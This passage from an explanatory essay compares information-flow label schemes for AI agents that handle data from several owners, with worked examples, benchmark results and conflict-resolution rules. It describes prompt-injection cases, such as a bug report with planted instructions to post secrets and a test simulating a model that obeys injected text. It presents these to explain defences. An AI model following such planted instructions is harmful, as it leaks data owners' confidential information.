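Reader lists also stay short. If an agent summarized messages that forty people had each sent only to Ana, the summary's decentralized label would have forty policies, while its reader list would contain only Ana. The forty policies serve no purpose if only Ana reads the summary. But if she wants to send it to Dita, the system has to ask those forty people for permission, and the reader list doesn't identify them.

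A practical design could use the short list for routine checks and keep a link from each output to its sources. If the check passes, the agent can send the message at once. If it fails, the system can look up which owners exclude the recipient. This would avoid most of the overhead of owner policies, but the system would have to preserve the links through every summary, saved file and handover to another agent.

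### The labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft has added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for the Python language. The labels in its documentation are simpler than those in the research paper. Microsoft gives each piece of content two values:

- **Integrity:** trusted or untrusted.
- **Confidentiality:** public, private or user identity. The last covers the most sensitive data, such as credentials and personal details.

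When the agent combines content, the result takes the more restrictive value on each scale. The documentation does not describe an owner or a list of readers.

A developer sets a limit on what each tool may send. In Microsoft's example, an agent that sorts bug reports can read a project's files and post public comments. An attacker submits a report with instructions to read a file of secrets and post its contents. The file is private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment. Three levels are enough here because nobody should post the secrets, no matter who owns them.

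They don't work as well for Ana. Her notes, Ben's email and Chen's budget would probably all be private, and so would the brief. An email tool that accepted private data could send the brief to both Dita and Eli, while one that accepted only public data could send it to neither. A developer could create separate tools for internal and outside addresses, which would handle these two recipients correctly, but they would also stop the agent from sending Ana's notes to Eli, whom she has allowed to read them.

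The developer can choose whether the system blocks a violating call or asks the user to approve it. The approval request names the tool and the label that caused the violation. Ana would learn that the agent tried to email private data, but she couldn't tell from the label that Ben and Chen had restricted the data.

If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it by default as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing safely, which is true for prompt injection, because a tool that refuses untrusted data won't run, but not for confidentiality. If the tool that reads the shared drive had no label, Chen's budget would count as public, and a tool with only a confidentiality limit could send it anywhere.

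Microsoft is also experimenting with reader lists. *Information-flow control*, a post by its engineers, describes a user named Alex who asks an agent to answer his email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both messages has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent isn't allowed to send it to Marco on its own.

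The post includes a sample policy for sending messages to a Teams channel. It compares the channel's current members with the permitted readers. If the decision to send came from a trusted context, the policy allows the message regardless of the result. Otherwise, it allows the message only if every member is a permitted reader. If any member is not, it asks the user to approve the message and lists the people who would newly gain access. If a similar policy governed Alex's reply, the agent would ask Alex whether Marco could see the figures, even if Priya had restricted them.

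This prototype carries its labels as metadata in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The sample label lists the permitted readers by user ID and has no field for an owner. The metadata format could hold a list of owner policies instead, and Microsoft says it wants to agree on a standard for labels with others who use the protocol. Adding owners would be easier before tools and agents depend on a format without them.

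## What do other multi-owner label schemes change?

Owner policies and at least three other kinds of label can separate Ben's restriction from Chen's, which a merged reader list can't do. *Disjunction category labels* express restrictions as a logical formula. The research operating systems Asbestos, HiStar and Flume attach tags to data and grant powers over each tag. The flow-limited authorization model and its successors make delegation part of the labels' logic. All of them can keep Ana's brief from Eli by default, but their requirements for releasing it to him differ.

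### Restrictions as a logical formula

*Disjunction Category Labels* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) proposes labels of the form ⟨S, I⟩, where S is a formula about confidentiality and I is a formula about integrity. Each formula joins clauses with "and" (∧), and each clause, which the paper calls a category, joins principals with "or" (∨). Public data has the formula True, which restricts nobody.

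Data may flow from one label to another under this rule, where ⇒ means "logically implies":

⟨S₁, I₁⟩ ⊑ ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ when S₂ ⇒ S₁ and I₁ ⇒ I₂.

For confidentiality, the destination's formula must imply the data's formula, so a flow can add restrictions but can't drop any. Combining two items gives

⟨S₁, I₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ = ⟨S₁ ∧ S₂, I₁ ∨ I₂⟩.

In Myers and Liskov's tax example, WebTax's intermediate results have the secrecy formula Bob ∧ Preparer, because both must consent before anyone sees them. Their integrity formula is Bob ∨ Preparer, because either party's data might have affected them.

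A program that acts for certain principals holds *privileges*, which are another formula, P. They loosen the rule as follows:

⟨S₁, I₁⟩ ⊑ₚ ⟨S₂, I₂⟩ when P ∧ S₂ ⇒ S₁ and P ∧ I₁ ⇒ I₂.

For a public destination S₂ is True, so a program may publish data exactly when P ⇒ S₁.

The obvious way to encode Ana's brief is to turn each reader list into a clause:

S = (Ana ∨ Dita ∨ Eli) ∧ (Ben ∨ Ana ∨ Dita) ∧ (Chen ∨ Ana ∨ Dita)

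An email to Dita is a destination with the formula Dita. Her name is in all three clauses, so Dita ⇒ S and the agent may send her the brief. Eli's name is only in the first clause, so he fails the check. The decentralized label gives the same results.

They stop matching when the agent uses Ana's privileges. Her name is in every clause, so Ana ⇒ S, and the agent could send the brief to Eli or post it on a public website without asking Ben or Chen. An equivalent form of the formula makes this easier to see:

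S = Ana ∨ Dita ∨ (Eli ∧ Ben ∧ Chen)

Ana and Dita can each release the brief alone. Ben and Chen can't release it even together, because neither satisfies the clause for Ana's notes.

In their paper, Stefan and colleagues call the principals in a clause its owners and trust each of them to uphold or bypass the restriction. The documentation for their label library on Hackage, an archive of Haskell software, likewise describes the secrecy formula as the minimum authority needed to make the data public. But *DCLabel Core*, the source code of an implementation on Hackage, describes a secrecy category as a limit on who can read, receive or propagate the data. The same clause determines both who can read the data and who can lift the restriction, so naming someone as a reader also makes that person an owner.

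In the paper's example, Bob and Alice file a joint tax return, and the clause (Bob ∨ Alice) lets either of them see the result. The decentralized label model needs an additional principal to do this, like the Thread that let either Ben or Ana release his email. Such a clause suits data that every reader may pass on, but not Ben's price, which he showed to Ana without giving her that right.

### Separating readers from owners

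One remedy is to name only the owners, which makes the brief's formula Ana ∧ Ben ∧ Chen. Ana's privileges then satisfy only her own clause. But Dita no longer appears in the formula, so the system has to keep the reader lists somewhere else. Stefan and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with one owner and several readers requires *clearance*, a limit on what a program may read.

*Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2012) describes how clearance works in LIO, a Haskell library that checks labels while a program runs. LIO gives the whole program a *current label*, which rises to cover everything the program reads. The program can write only to destinations that this label may flow to, and the label can never rise above the program's clearance.

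In one example, Clarice uses a conference review system and has a conflict of interest over one paper. If her clearance excludes reviews of that paper, her program can't retrieve them. Blocking only the program's output would protect the reviews less well, because a program that had already read a review could compare it with a guess and run forever if they matched. Anyone watching would learn whether the guess was right from whether the program stopped.

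For the brief, a system could give Ana's and Dita's programs clearance up to Ana ∧ Ben ∧ Chen and put the same formula on Dita's email address. Eli's address would have only the formula Ana. The agent could then send the brief to Dita, but it would need Ben's and Chen's privileges to send it to Eli. The drawback is that clearance is set per person, not per item, so Dita could also read anything else with the formula Ben, including a message Ben meant only for Ana, unless he used a different principal for each reader list.

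The reader lists can stay in the label if each person has two names. Let "Ben" stand for the power to release Ben's data, and let r(Ben) be a read-only name that labels the places where Ben receives data. No program may ever hold a read-only name as a privilege. The brief then has these three clauses, joined by "and":

- Ana ∨ r(Ana) ∨ r(Dita) ∨ r(Eli)
- Ben ∨ r(Ben) ∨ r(Ana) ∨ r(Dita)
- Chen ∨ r(Chen) ∨ r(Ana) ∨ r(Dita)

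Dita's address has the formula r(Dita), which satisfies every clause. For Eli, the agent must show that P ∧ r(Eli) ⇒ S. If P is Ana, the check fails on Ben's and Chen's clauses. If P is Ben ∧ Chen, it passes, because r(Eli) satisfies Ana's clause. Publishing the brief requires the authority of all three owners. These results match Myers and Liskov's release rule.

Stefan and colleagues already use names that no code can hold alone as a privilege, but for a different purpose. Their "pseudo-principals" record which component handled a piece of data, so that a mail system can check that every message went through the spam filter. Read-only names would need the same protection, because a program that obtained r(Ana) as a privilege could release the brief.

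This encoding also allows narrow delegation. A program with privileges P can give another program any privilege that P implies, and Ben's privilege implies any clause that names him. He could therefore give a release program his whole clause as its privilege. The program could remove that clause from the brief's label, but it could not remove his clauses from emails with shorter reader lists. Adding a unique, unused name to the clause would limit the privilege to a single email. The authority in Myers and Liskov's basic rule, by contrast, covers everything Ben owns.

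Ben could also take the privilege back. Stefan and colleagues propose recording the chain of programs through which each privilege passed. If Ben revoked the release program's privilege, any program that had received the privilege from it would lose it too.

The two kinds of label are still not interchangeable. *A Theory of Information-Flow Labels*, a preliminary 2012 paper by Montagu, Pierce and colleagues, compares label schemes by whether one can reproduce the behavior of another. It reports that disjunction category labels and decentralized labels without acts-for relations can reproduce each other's ordering of labels, but that neither scheme can reproduce the other when the comparison includes the authority to make exceptions. The read-only names give the right answers for Ana's brief, but they may not translate every decentralized policy.

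### LIO inside an agent

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use LIO and disjunction category labels in ELBA, an agent system they first described in May 2026 and have since revised. An ELBA agent acts by writing Haskell programs:

1. The developer's code gives the model a prompt, a set of functions it may use, and the type of result it must produce.
2. The model writes a program.
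3. The Haskell typechecker accepts the program or returns an error, in which case the model tries again.
4. An interpreter runs the accepted program.

The required type can rule out ordinary input and output, leaving only functions that check labels. If the model wrote a program to send a file directly over the network, the typechecker would reject it before it ran. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds when those programs call a model, because the generated code must pass the same typechecker. LIO checks the labels themselves at run time, so a program that breaks a confidentiality rule runs until it reaches the forbidden step, then stops with an error.

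A program can also call the model again, which creates a subagent. ELBA confines the subagent with toLabeled, an LIO function that runs part of a program separately and seals the result in a labeled container. In Ana's case, a subagent could read Ben's email and Chen's budget and write the brief. The subagent's current label would rise, but the main agent's label would stay the same unless the main agent opened the container. The main agent could hand the sealed brief to an email tool, which would compare the brief's label with each recipient.

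ELBA's subagent, unlike CaMeL's reading model, can use tools as long as its current label allows each action. For example, a subagent that had read Chen's budget could still search the shared drive for last year's figures, but it couldn't write to Eli.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems on the Slack part of AgentDojo. The table shows how many of the 21 user tasks each system completed when there was no attack.

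| Model | ELBA, with policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | CaMeL, no policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 13 |

With policies on, ELBA completed nearly twice as many tasks as CaMeL but still fewer than half. The sample is only 21 tasks, and for at least one model the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The lead is clearer in the larger set of 105 task-attack combinations, where ELBA with policies completed 43 to 52 tasks against the benchmark's direct attacks and CaMeL completed 23 to 30. ELBA took about three times as long to run, mainly because it calls the model again as new data comes in.

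Both systems resisted every attack in the benchmark even with policies off, so the attacks didn't test the policies much. The researchers therefore simulated a model that always follows injected instructions. Whenever a subagent received data containing an attack, they deleted its real task and left only the attacker's text as its prompt. ELBA resisted all 735 attempts for each model with policies on, and between 425 and 621 with them off. But turning the policies on also reduced the number of completed tasks, for example from 523 to 351 with Opus 4.7.

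None of ELBA's reported tests involves several data owners. The paper mentions a rule that customer A's data must never reach customer B, but only as an example of what a developer might want. The policies in the Slack test reduce an agent's privileges to those of the source it has just read, which is a good defence against planted instructions. ELBA's lead over CaMeL is therefore no evidence of how ELBA would handle the case of Ben and Chen.

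LIO supports the necessary labels, but a developer writing them would have to avoid the plain encoding, in which reader lists are ordinary clauses. With that encoding, a well-typed program could release the brief to Eli if the agent held Ana's privileges. Waye, Buiras and colleagues (2015) warn more generally in *It's My Privilege* that inappropriate use of privileges can compromise security in systems with these labels.

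### Tags and the power to remove them

Operating systems can track information without examining a program's variables. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that puts the checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls communication between running programs. HiStar and Flume build on this approach, and LIO's rising label comes from Asbestos and HiStar.

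Flume's scheme is the simplest. A *tag* is a token with no built-in meaning, and a secrecy label is a set of tags. Suppose the tags a, b and c mark data under Ana's, Ben's and Chen's policies, respectively. Each tag has two *capabilities*. The holder of b⁺ may add b to its own label, which lets it receive Ben's data, and the holder of b⁻ may remove b.

To change its label from S to S′, a process needs

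t⁺ for every tag t in S′ − S, and t⁻ for every tag t in S − S′.

Without special capabilities, a process can send data only to a destination whose label includes all of its own tags.

A process that has read all three items and written the brief has the label {a, b, c}. The outside world has the empty label, {}, so exporting the brief requires removing every tag. Ana can supply the capability a⁻, which leaves {b, c}. If Ben supplies b⁻ but Chen refuses to supply c⁻, the label is {c} and the process cannot export the brief.

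Tags separate reading from releasing without any special encoding. Dita would get a⁺, b⁺ and c⁺, and her mailbox could have the label {a, b, c}, so the agent could send her the brief. Her programs couldn't export it because they would have none of the removal capabilities (a⁻, b⁻ and c⁻). Eli would get only a⁺ and a mailbox labeled {a}. To send him the brief, the agent would need b⁻ and c⁻ but not a⁻, which matches the result under Myers and Liskov's scheme.

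Releases are less precise, though. If Ben lends b⁻, the process removes his restriction from the brief entirely, and his policy no longer stops Eli from forwarding it. Giving Eli b⁺ instead would keep the tag on the brief but also let him read Ben's original email and anything else with that tag. To add only Eli, and only for the brief, Ben would need a new tag with a longer list of readers, and a program with b⁻ would have to replace the old tag with the new one. With an owner policy, the same release only requires adding Eli to one list of readers.

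A tag doesn't identify its owner either. If the kernel blocks an email because of tag c, the agent needs a separate record to find out that it should ask Chen. Asbestos and HiStar use a richer notation that assigns each tag a level, including a special level for a process that owns the tag. Stefan and colleagues show how to translate simple disjunction category labels into this notation, but a clause with an "or" also requires the system to share privileges among the principals in the clause.

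The kernel's checks apply to programs in any language, which helps agents that run shell commands. But these systems label whole processes, so label creep would soon affect a long-running process that handled all of Ana's mail. Asbestos partly solves this with *event processes*, which are isolated contexts inside a larger process. They let one service act for many users without mixing their data, and an agent could similarly use a separate context for each draft.

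### Delegating one power without the other

Under Myers and Liskov's basic acts-for relation, one principal can't give another its power to read data without also giving its power to release data. Stefan and colleagues also object that every check depends on a central record of who acts for whom, even though each principal can add to that record.

Arden, Liu and Myers's flow-limited authorization model (FLAM), from 2015, treats delegation and information flow within one theory. Ren, Acay and Myers (2025), in *An Algebraic Approach to Asymmetric Delegation and Polymorphic Label Inference*, build on that line of work. Their labels are pairs ⟨p, q⟩, in which p is a formula over principals for confidentiality and q is one for integrity. They also keep two lists of delegations, θ_c for confidentiality and θ_i for integrity. The flow rule is

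⟨p, q⟩ ⊑ ⟨p′, q′⟩ when θ_c ⊨ p′ ≤ p and θ_i ⊨ q ≤ q′.

Here "θ_c ⊨ p′ ≤ p" means that p′ acts for p, given the confidentiality delegations. Under Ren and colleagues' definition, one principal acts for another if every attacker who fits the stated delegations and controls the first also controls the second. Each delegation rules out some attackers, because trusting someone means ignoring the possibility that they are the attacker.

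*Asymmetric delegation* means that the two lists can differ, so Alice can delegate confidentiality to Bob without delegating integrity, or the reverse. If she delegates confidentiality, he may observe everything she can. If she delegates integrity, she trusts that the information he accepts hasn't been maliciously altered.

Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a classic problem in cryptography, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Ana's question about whether Ben's price fits within Chen's ceiling has the same form. The price has the label ⟨Ben, Ben⟩ and the ceiling has the label ⟨Chen, Chen⟩, so the answer has

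⟨Ben ∧ Chen, Ben ∨ Chen⟩.

Ren and colleagues require the answer to be at least as trusted as it is secret before a program releases it. This condition helps enforce *nonmalleable information flow*, which bars the release of untrusted data and the endorsement of secret data. Without it, Ben could repeatedly submit false prices and work out Chen's ceiling from the answers. The answer fails the condition at first because its trust level, Ben ∨ Chen, is weaker than its secrecy level, Ben ∧ Chen.

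Now suppose that Ben and Chen trust each other to supply honest figures but not to see each other's data. They can delegate integrity to each other and leave confidentiality alone. For integrity, the two names become equivalent:

Ben ∨ Chen = Ben ∨ Ben = Ben = Ben ∧ Ben = Ben ∧ Chen

The answer now passes, and each party's figure stays secret from the other. An ordinary acts-for relation in both directions would also have made the names equivalent for confidentiality, so each party could have read the other's data. Ren and colleagues implemented their scheme in Viaduct, a compiler that turns such programs into cryptographic protocols. For a comparison like this one, Ben might not have to send his price to Ana's company.

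Delegations also keep labels short. In the older version of Viaduct, programmers had to write the participants' mutual trust into every label, so adding a third participant meant editing all of them. With delegations, programmers declare the new participant and add one line stating whom that participant trusts.

The whole brief needs more care because delegation passes along a chain. If Ben delegated confidentiality to Ana, and Ana delegated hers to Eli so that he could read her notes, Eli could read Ben's email too. A safer encoding gives each item its own principal. The brief's confidentiality formula becomes Notes ∧ Email ∧ Budget, and θ_c contains these delegations:

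- Notes delegates to Ana, Dita and Eli.
- Email delegates to Ben, Ana and Dita.
- Budget delegates to Chen, Ana and Dita.

Dita then acts for all three items, but Eli acts for only one. To send Eli the brief, the system would need new delegations from Email and Budget, and it should accept those delegations only from Ben and Chen. They would also give Eli access to the original email and budget, unless the system first gave the brief a separate principal.

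A program could instead release the brief with an explicit relabeling statement, but the nonmalleability check doesn't establish that Ben agreed. Suppose Ana types a note about Ben's price, and the note has the label ⟨Email, Ana⟩. It passes the check because Ana can already read Ben's email, so she can't learn anything new by influencing its release, although Eli can. The check guards against people using a release to discover a secret, but Ben objects to a reader passing on what she already knows. A system for Ana's agent would still need an owner-by-owner test like Myers and Liskov's.

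### Who may read, who may release

For Ana's brief, read-only names and tags both give the same results as the decentralized label. Tags suit an agent that runs arbitrary programs, while formulas suit one like ELBA that already uses LIO. Owner policies are still the easiest to explain to Ben, because they show in one line what he decided and who else may see his data.

| Scheme | Who may read | Who may release | How delegation works |
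|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized labels | Readers whom every owner permits | Each owner, for their own policy | Acts-for relations, which pass on all of a principal's powers |
| Disjunction category labels, plain clauses | Anyone named in every clause | Any group that satisfies every clause, including a single reader named in all of them | A program hands over its privileges or a weaker version of them |
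| Disjunction category labels, read-only names | Anyone whose read-only name is in every clause | Each owner, for their own clause | As above, but no program may hold a read-only name |
| Operating-system tags, as in Flume | Holders of the adding capability for every tag | Holders of the removal capability for each tag that the recipient's label lacks | Processes pass on adding and removal capabilities separately |
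| Asymmetric delegation | Principals who act for every item in confidentiality | A program whose data is at least as trusted as it is secret; owners' consent needs a separate check | Separate delegations for confidentiality and integrity |

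## Whose policy governs a joint output when the owners disagree?

Suppose Ana's agent asks the others whether it may send the brief to Eli. Chen agrees, Ben refuses, and Ana still wants it sent. Under Myers and Liskov's rule, Ben's refusal blocks it, because the rule treats everyone whose data the model read as an owner of the brief and lets any owner veto sending it. A system could change either part of that rule.

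### Who has a stake in the brief?

If every item in the model's context counts as an input to the output, everyone who restricted an item can veto the output. This is safe, but it gives many people a veto, including those whose data the agent opened but didn't use.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes labeling an output based only on the items the model needed to write it. The method tests whether the model would have been about as likely to write the same text without some of the items.

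Let x be the prompt, C the set of items in the context and y the text the model wrote. The cautious label for y is L, the join of the labels of everything in C. To test a less restrictive label L′, the method keeps only the items that L′ covers:

S = {c in C : ℓ(c) ⊑ L′}

Here ℓ(c) is the label of item c. The label L′ is acceptable, or *λ-similar* to L, when

U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, S) ≤ λ.

U measures how well the model predicts the text. Siddiqui and colleagues use negative perplexity for U. Perplexity is low when the model assigns a high probability to each successive word. The developer chooses the tolerance, λ.

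For example, suppose the text has a perplexity of 1.5 with all three of Ana's items and 1.6 without Chen's file. The difference of 0.1 is less than λ = 0.2, so Chen's policy doesn't apply to the text. Removing either Ben's email or Chen's file would probably make the sentence about the offer fitting within the budget much less likely, so both men's policies would still apply to that sentence.

The search starts from the full context, tries less restrictive labels and, whenever one passes, tries labels that are less restrictive still. It can end with several answers. If Ana's notes and Ben's email both describe what she wants to buy, either would support a sentence describing it, so the application has to choose between their labels. This choice could leave Ben without a say over his own price if Ana's notes of a phone call with him also mentioned it.

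After choosing a label, the system runs the model again on the reduced context and releases only the new text. This step protects an owner whom the search leaves out by mistake. If the system removed Chen's policy from the original brief, a wrong estimate would disclose his budget to Eli. A brief written without Chen's file can't use its contents, so the same mistake makes the brief less complete or less accurate. The protection holds even if an attacker misleads the search.

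A small leak remains, because the search uses Chen's file to decide whether to drop it. Someone who knew how the system worked might learn a little from receiving a version without his data. Siddiqui and colleagues note that when the system knows the recipient in advance, it can avoid this by skipping the search and retrieving only items that the intended label allows. Ana named Eli at the start, so her agent could do this. The search is more useful when nobody knows yet who will read the text, as with a summary saved for later.

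### How well the estimates work

The researchers tested the method on 40 handwritten conversations in which an assistant searched the web, an email account or a calendar. The labels marked sources as high or low integrity. In 20 of the conversations, the assistant didn't need the low-integrity source, so a perfect method would have improved the label. The alternative in the table is to ask the model which sources influenced its answer.

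| Model | Labels improved by the search | Labels improved by asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 85% | 45% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 95% | 80% |

In at most two cases, the search dropped a label it should have kept. These are good results, but the test used models from 2023 and only two labels on a single scale, with no competing owners.

Another of their tests is closer to Ana's situation. Each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, as if it had a separate owner, which gives 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible combinations. The search found exactly the right set of answers for 86% of the questions, while asking the model succeeded for 2% with the smaller model and 13% with the larger. The documents were simple invented records, such as dates of birth.

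Ordinary prose was harder. In a test on news articles, 23% of the less restrictive labels proposed by the search with the smaller model wrongly left out a source. An owner could reasonably object if a system relied on such estimates and did not rewrite the text.

The search can also require many checks when no owner's label covers another's. Three owners give at most seven combinations to check, but forty could give about a trillion. Siddiqui and colleagues expect most searches to stop much earlier, because removing a needed item rules out everything below it.

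For the disputed brief, counting influence changes little. Ben's price supports the main conclusion, so he has a stake under either approach.

### Rules borrowed from social media

A shared agent needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, according to Yang and colleagues. Without one, a model may favor whoever writes most assertively. Most candidate rules come from research on social networks, where a photo or post often concerns several people who want different audiences for it.

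*Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks* (Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen, 2013) lets four kinds of people set policies for an item: the owner of the page where it appears, the contributor who posted it there, the stakeholders tagged in it, and the disseminator who shares it onward. The original policies still apply however many times people reshare the item. If a mailbox worked like one of these pages, Ana would be the owner of Ben's email to her and Ben would be its contributor, so both could set policies for it.

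A conflict exists, in the definition that Pang and Zhang (2013), in *A New Access Control Scheme for Facebook-style Social Networks*, give, when one person's policy admits someone whom another's keeps out. Comparing the wording of policies isn't enough to find one. Ben and Chen could both write "my colleagues" and mean entirely different people. A system therefore has to work out each owner's decision about each recipient. With 1 for "allow" and 0 for "refuse", the decisions about Dita and Eli are now:

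- Ana: (1, 1)
- Ben: (1, 0)
- Chen: (1, 1)

Everyone accepts Dita, so only Eli is in dispute.

| Rule | May Eli read the brief? |
|---|---|
| Consensus: every owner must agree | No, because Ben refuses |
| The uploader decides | Yes, because Ana is sending it |
| Majority vote | Yes, by two to one |
| Weighted vote | Depends on the weights |
| Ranked authority | Depends on who ranks highest |
| Negotiation | Depends on how much each side stands to gain or lose |

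Social networks have mostly let the uploader decide. This needs no consultation, but it gives Ben no protection from Ana.

Majority voting is less fair than it seems, because two of the three voters work for Ana's company, and Ben has no reason to accept being outvoted by his customer's staff. The result also depends on whose files the agent reads. If Chen had refused as well, Ana would have lost two to one, but she could have won three to two by telling the agent to consult files from two willing colleagues.

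As Pang and Zhang describe it, Hu and colleagues' weighted scheme adds up the votes and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is one half and the weights are equal, Ana and Chen have two thirds of the vote and the brief goes out. If Ben has half the weight and the others a quarter each, Ana and Chen reach only one half and the brief is withheld. Whoever sets the weights therefore largely decides the dispute in advance. Ranking people by authority, as in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, has the same problem, because someone has to assign the ranks.

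Another version of the scheme adds up how sensitive each person considers the item. Suppose Ben rates the brief 0.9 out of 1, Chen 0.2 and Ana 0.1. The total is 1.2 out of a possible 3. If the cutoff is half the maximum, the scheme would release the brief even though Ben has a lot to lose, because Chen and Ana have little to lose and rated it low.

### Negotiating over recipients

In *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media*, Such and Rovatsos (2014) designed a negotiation between two people's software agents. Each agent scores possible outcomes, giving lower scores to those that are further from its user's preferred policy or require more individual exceptions. Each agent then proposes an outcome, and they adopt the one with the higher product of the two agents' scores.

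In one example, two people appear in a photo that four friends might see. One person in the photo wants only the first two friends to see it, while the other wants all four to see it.

| Friends admitted | First person's score | Second person's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| First, second and fourth | 7.5 | 7.5 | 56.25 |
| First, second and third | 9 | 7.5 | 67.5 |
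| All four | 6 | 10 | 60 |

They settle on admitting the third friend but not the fourth. Neither gets exactly what they wanted, but neither gives up much.

Ana and Ben have less to trade, because they disagree about only one person. Suppose Ana scores sending the brief at 10 and withholding it at 6, while Ben scores them at 2 and 10. The products are 20 for sending and 60 for withholding, so Eli doesn't get the brief. If Ana scored withholding at 1 instead, its product would fall to 10, and Eli would get the brief despite Ben's strong objection. The rule also gives Ana a reason to exaggerate how badly she needs Eli's advice.

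The number of outcomes doubles with each disputed recipient, so Such and Rovatsos developed faster approximate methods. Ana and Ben would probably do better to negotiate over content. Ben might agree to let Eli know the delivery date but not the price, which isn't possible under a protocol that covers only recipients.

### Taking account of how much people mind

The rules so far either ignore the strength of Ben's objection or let other people's interests cancel it out. Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, tried to predict when people would give way to one another. Their program, which they call a mediator, works as follows:

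1. It compares everyone's decisions about each possible viewer. If it finds a conflict, it holds the item back.
2. For each person, it estimates how sensitive the item is and how important the disputed viewer is.
3. It combines the two into a score for the person's willingness to give way.
4. It applies a set of rules to those scores and proposes a solution.
5. If everyone accepts, it applies the solution. Otherwise they have to negotiate for themselves.

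The estimates use *tie strength*, a measure of how close two people are, on a scale from 0 to a maximum δ. A person who shares an item only with close friends presumably considers it sensitive. The sensitivity S is the lowest tie strength that gets a friend access, averaged over the person's groups of friends. The importance I is the gap between the person's tie to the disputed viewer and the tie strength normally needed for access. The willingness to give way is then

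W = ½ [(δ − I)/(δ + I) + (δ − S)/(δ + S)].

A willingness score above 0.5 counts as high. In the paper's example, Alice doesn't want Eve to see a photo. With δ = 5, I = 1 and S = 2, Alice's willingness to give way is ½(4/6 + 3/7), or about 0.55, so the mediator predicts that she will.

Three rules turn these scores into a proposal:

- **I do not mind.** Someone with high willingness gives way.
- **I understand.** Someone who strongly wants to share gives way to someone who strongly objects.
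- **No concession.** In all other cases, the person holds firm.

If everyone's willingness is high, the majority decides, and the uploader gets an extra vote in a tie.

Suppose these scores could describe Ben. If he normally shares prices only with close contacts (S = 4) and doesn't know Eli (a tie strength of 0), then I = 4 and W = ½(1/9 + 1/9), or about 0.11. The mediator would propose withholding the brief, however much Ana wanted it sent. If he shared prices widely (S = 1), then I = 1 and W would be about 0.67. The mediator would predict that he would give way, and since the other two favor sending the brief, it would propose sending it. In effect, the mechanism gives a veto only to people who mind a lot.

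### What the user study found

Such and Criado compared the mechanism with what people said they would do. They worried that volunteers would hold back their own sensitive photos, so they showed each of 50 participants ten photos and asked them to imagine being a particular person in each. The participant chose who could see the photo. The software then made up a conflict in which other people in the photo wanted the opposite decision for one viewer. The participant read how close they were to that viewer and said whether they would give way.

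This produced 500 scenarios. "I do not mind" applied to 172 of them, "I understand" to 111 and "no concession" to 217. The mechanism matched participants' choices most often, followed by the veto, majority voting and letting the uploader decide. The participants' age, sex, job and concern about privacy did not significantly affect how often they followed the rule that applied.

People respected objections often enough for a veto to outperform a vote, but gave way often enough for a strict veto to block some sharing that everyone would have accepted. However, the evidence is about imagined conflicts over photos, and friends have reasons to accommodate one another that a supplier and a customer may lack. Tie strength is also a poor guide to business confidentiality, since Ben might share a price with a customer he hardly knows and hide it from a close friend at a rival firm. A system for Ana's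 agent would do better to ask Ben how much he minds a disclosure.

Predicting accurately what people usually do also doesn't entitle anyone to override a person who does something else. Such and Criado avoid this problem because their mediator only proposes a solution, which takes effect only if everyone affected accepts it. Their mechanism therefore requires consensus too, although they suggest letting users choose to accept every proposal automatically.

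### The argument for a veto

Under consensus, nobody else's choice can send an owner's data to a reader that owner refused. Adding another owner to the brief can only reduce the number of readers, so Ben doesn't need to know who else contributed or whether they are careful. Under majority voting he would need to know both, because any new contributor might vote against him. Consensus is therefore well suited to people who don't trust one another, the situation Myers and Liskov had in mind.

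Wrongly sending the brief is also harder to correct than wrongly withholding it, because Ana can send a withheld brief tomorrow, but Eli can't forget the price once he has read it. Delay sometimes does permanent harm too, for example if an offer expires before Eli can advise on it, but Ana can usually foresee that harm and ask Ben to reconsider.

### The objections

If every owner must agree, a single refusal blocks everyone, and a refusal becomes more likely as the number of owners grows. If each owner independently agreed 95% of the time, ten owners would all agree about 60% of the time and forty owners about 13%. Pang and Zhang give an example in which three people appear in a photo. One would let Frank and Charlie see it, another only Eve, and the third Eve and Danny. No outsider is on all three lists, so nobody outside the photo may see it. Pang and Zhang call this solution too restrictive.

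Such and Criado make a similar complaint about photos that nobody considers sensitive. Two people pose in front of a monument, and one has a friend the other barely knows. A veto based on their usual settings would keep the photo from that friend, though the other person would probably agree to share it if asked.

Some owners never answer. Ben may be on holiday or may have left his firm, and Ana may have no way to reach Farah, whose illness Ben mentioned in his second email. Under consensus, their silence counts as refusal, which protects them but leaves Ana with no way to change the result.

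A refusal can also disclose information. If Ana tells Eli that Ben won't let him see the brief, Eli learns that Ben is a likely supplier. If Ben refuses only when his price is unusually low, anyone who knows this habit can infer the low price from his refusal. This is an implicit flow of the kind Denning described, with a person's decision in place of a program's branch. Even an unexplained delay could be revealing if Dita mentions to Eli that she has already read the brief.

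These are serious drawbacks, but much of the first one comes from treating the brief as indivisible. Ben has a good claim to keep his price from Eli, but a veto over the whole brief also lets him withhold Ana's notes, over which he has no such claim.

### Writing the brief again without Ben's data

The agent can leave out Ben's email and write a new brief from Ana's notes and Chen's budget. Once Chen has added Eli to his policy, the new label is

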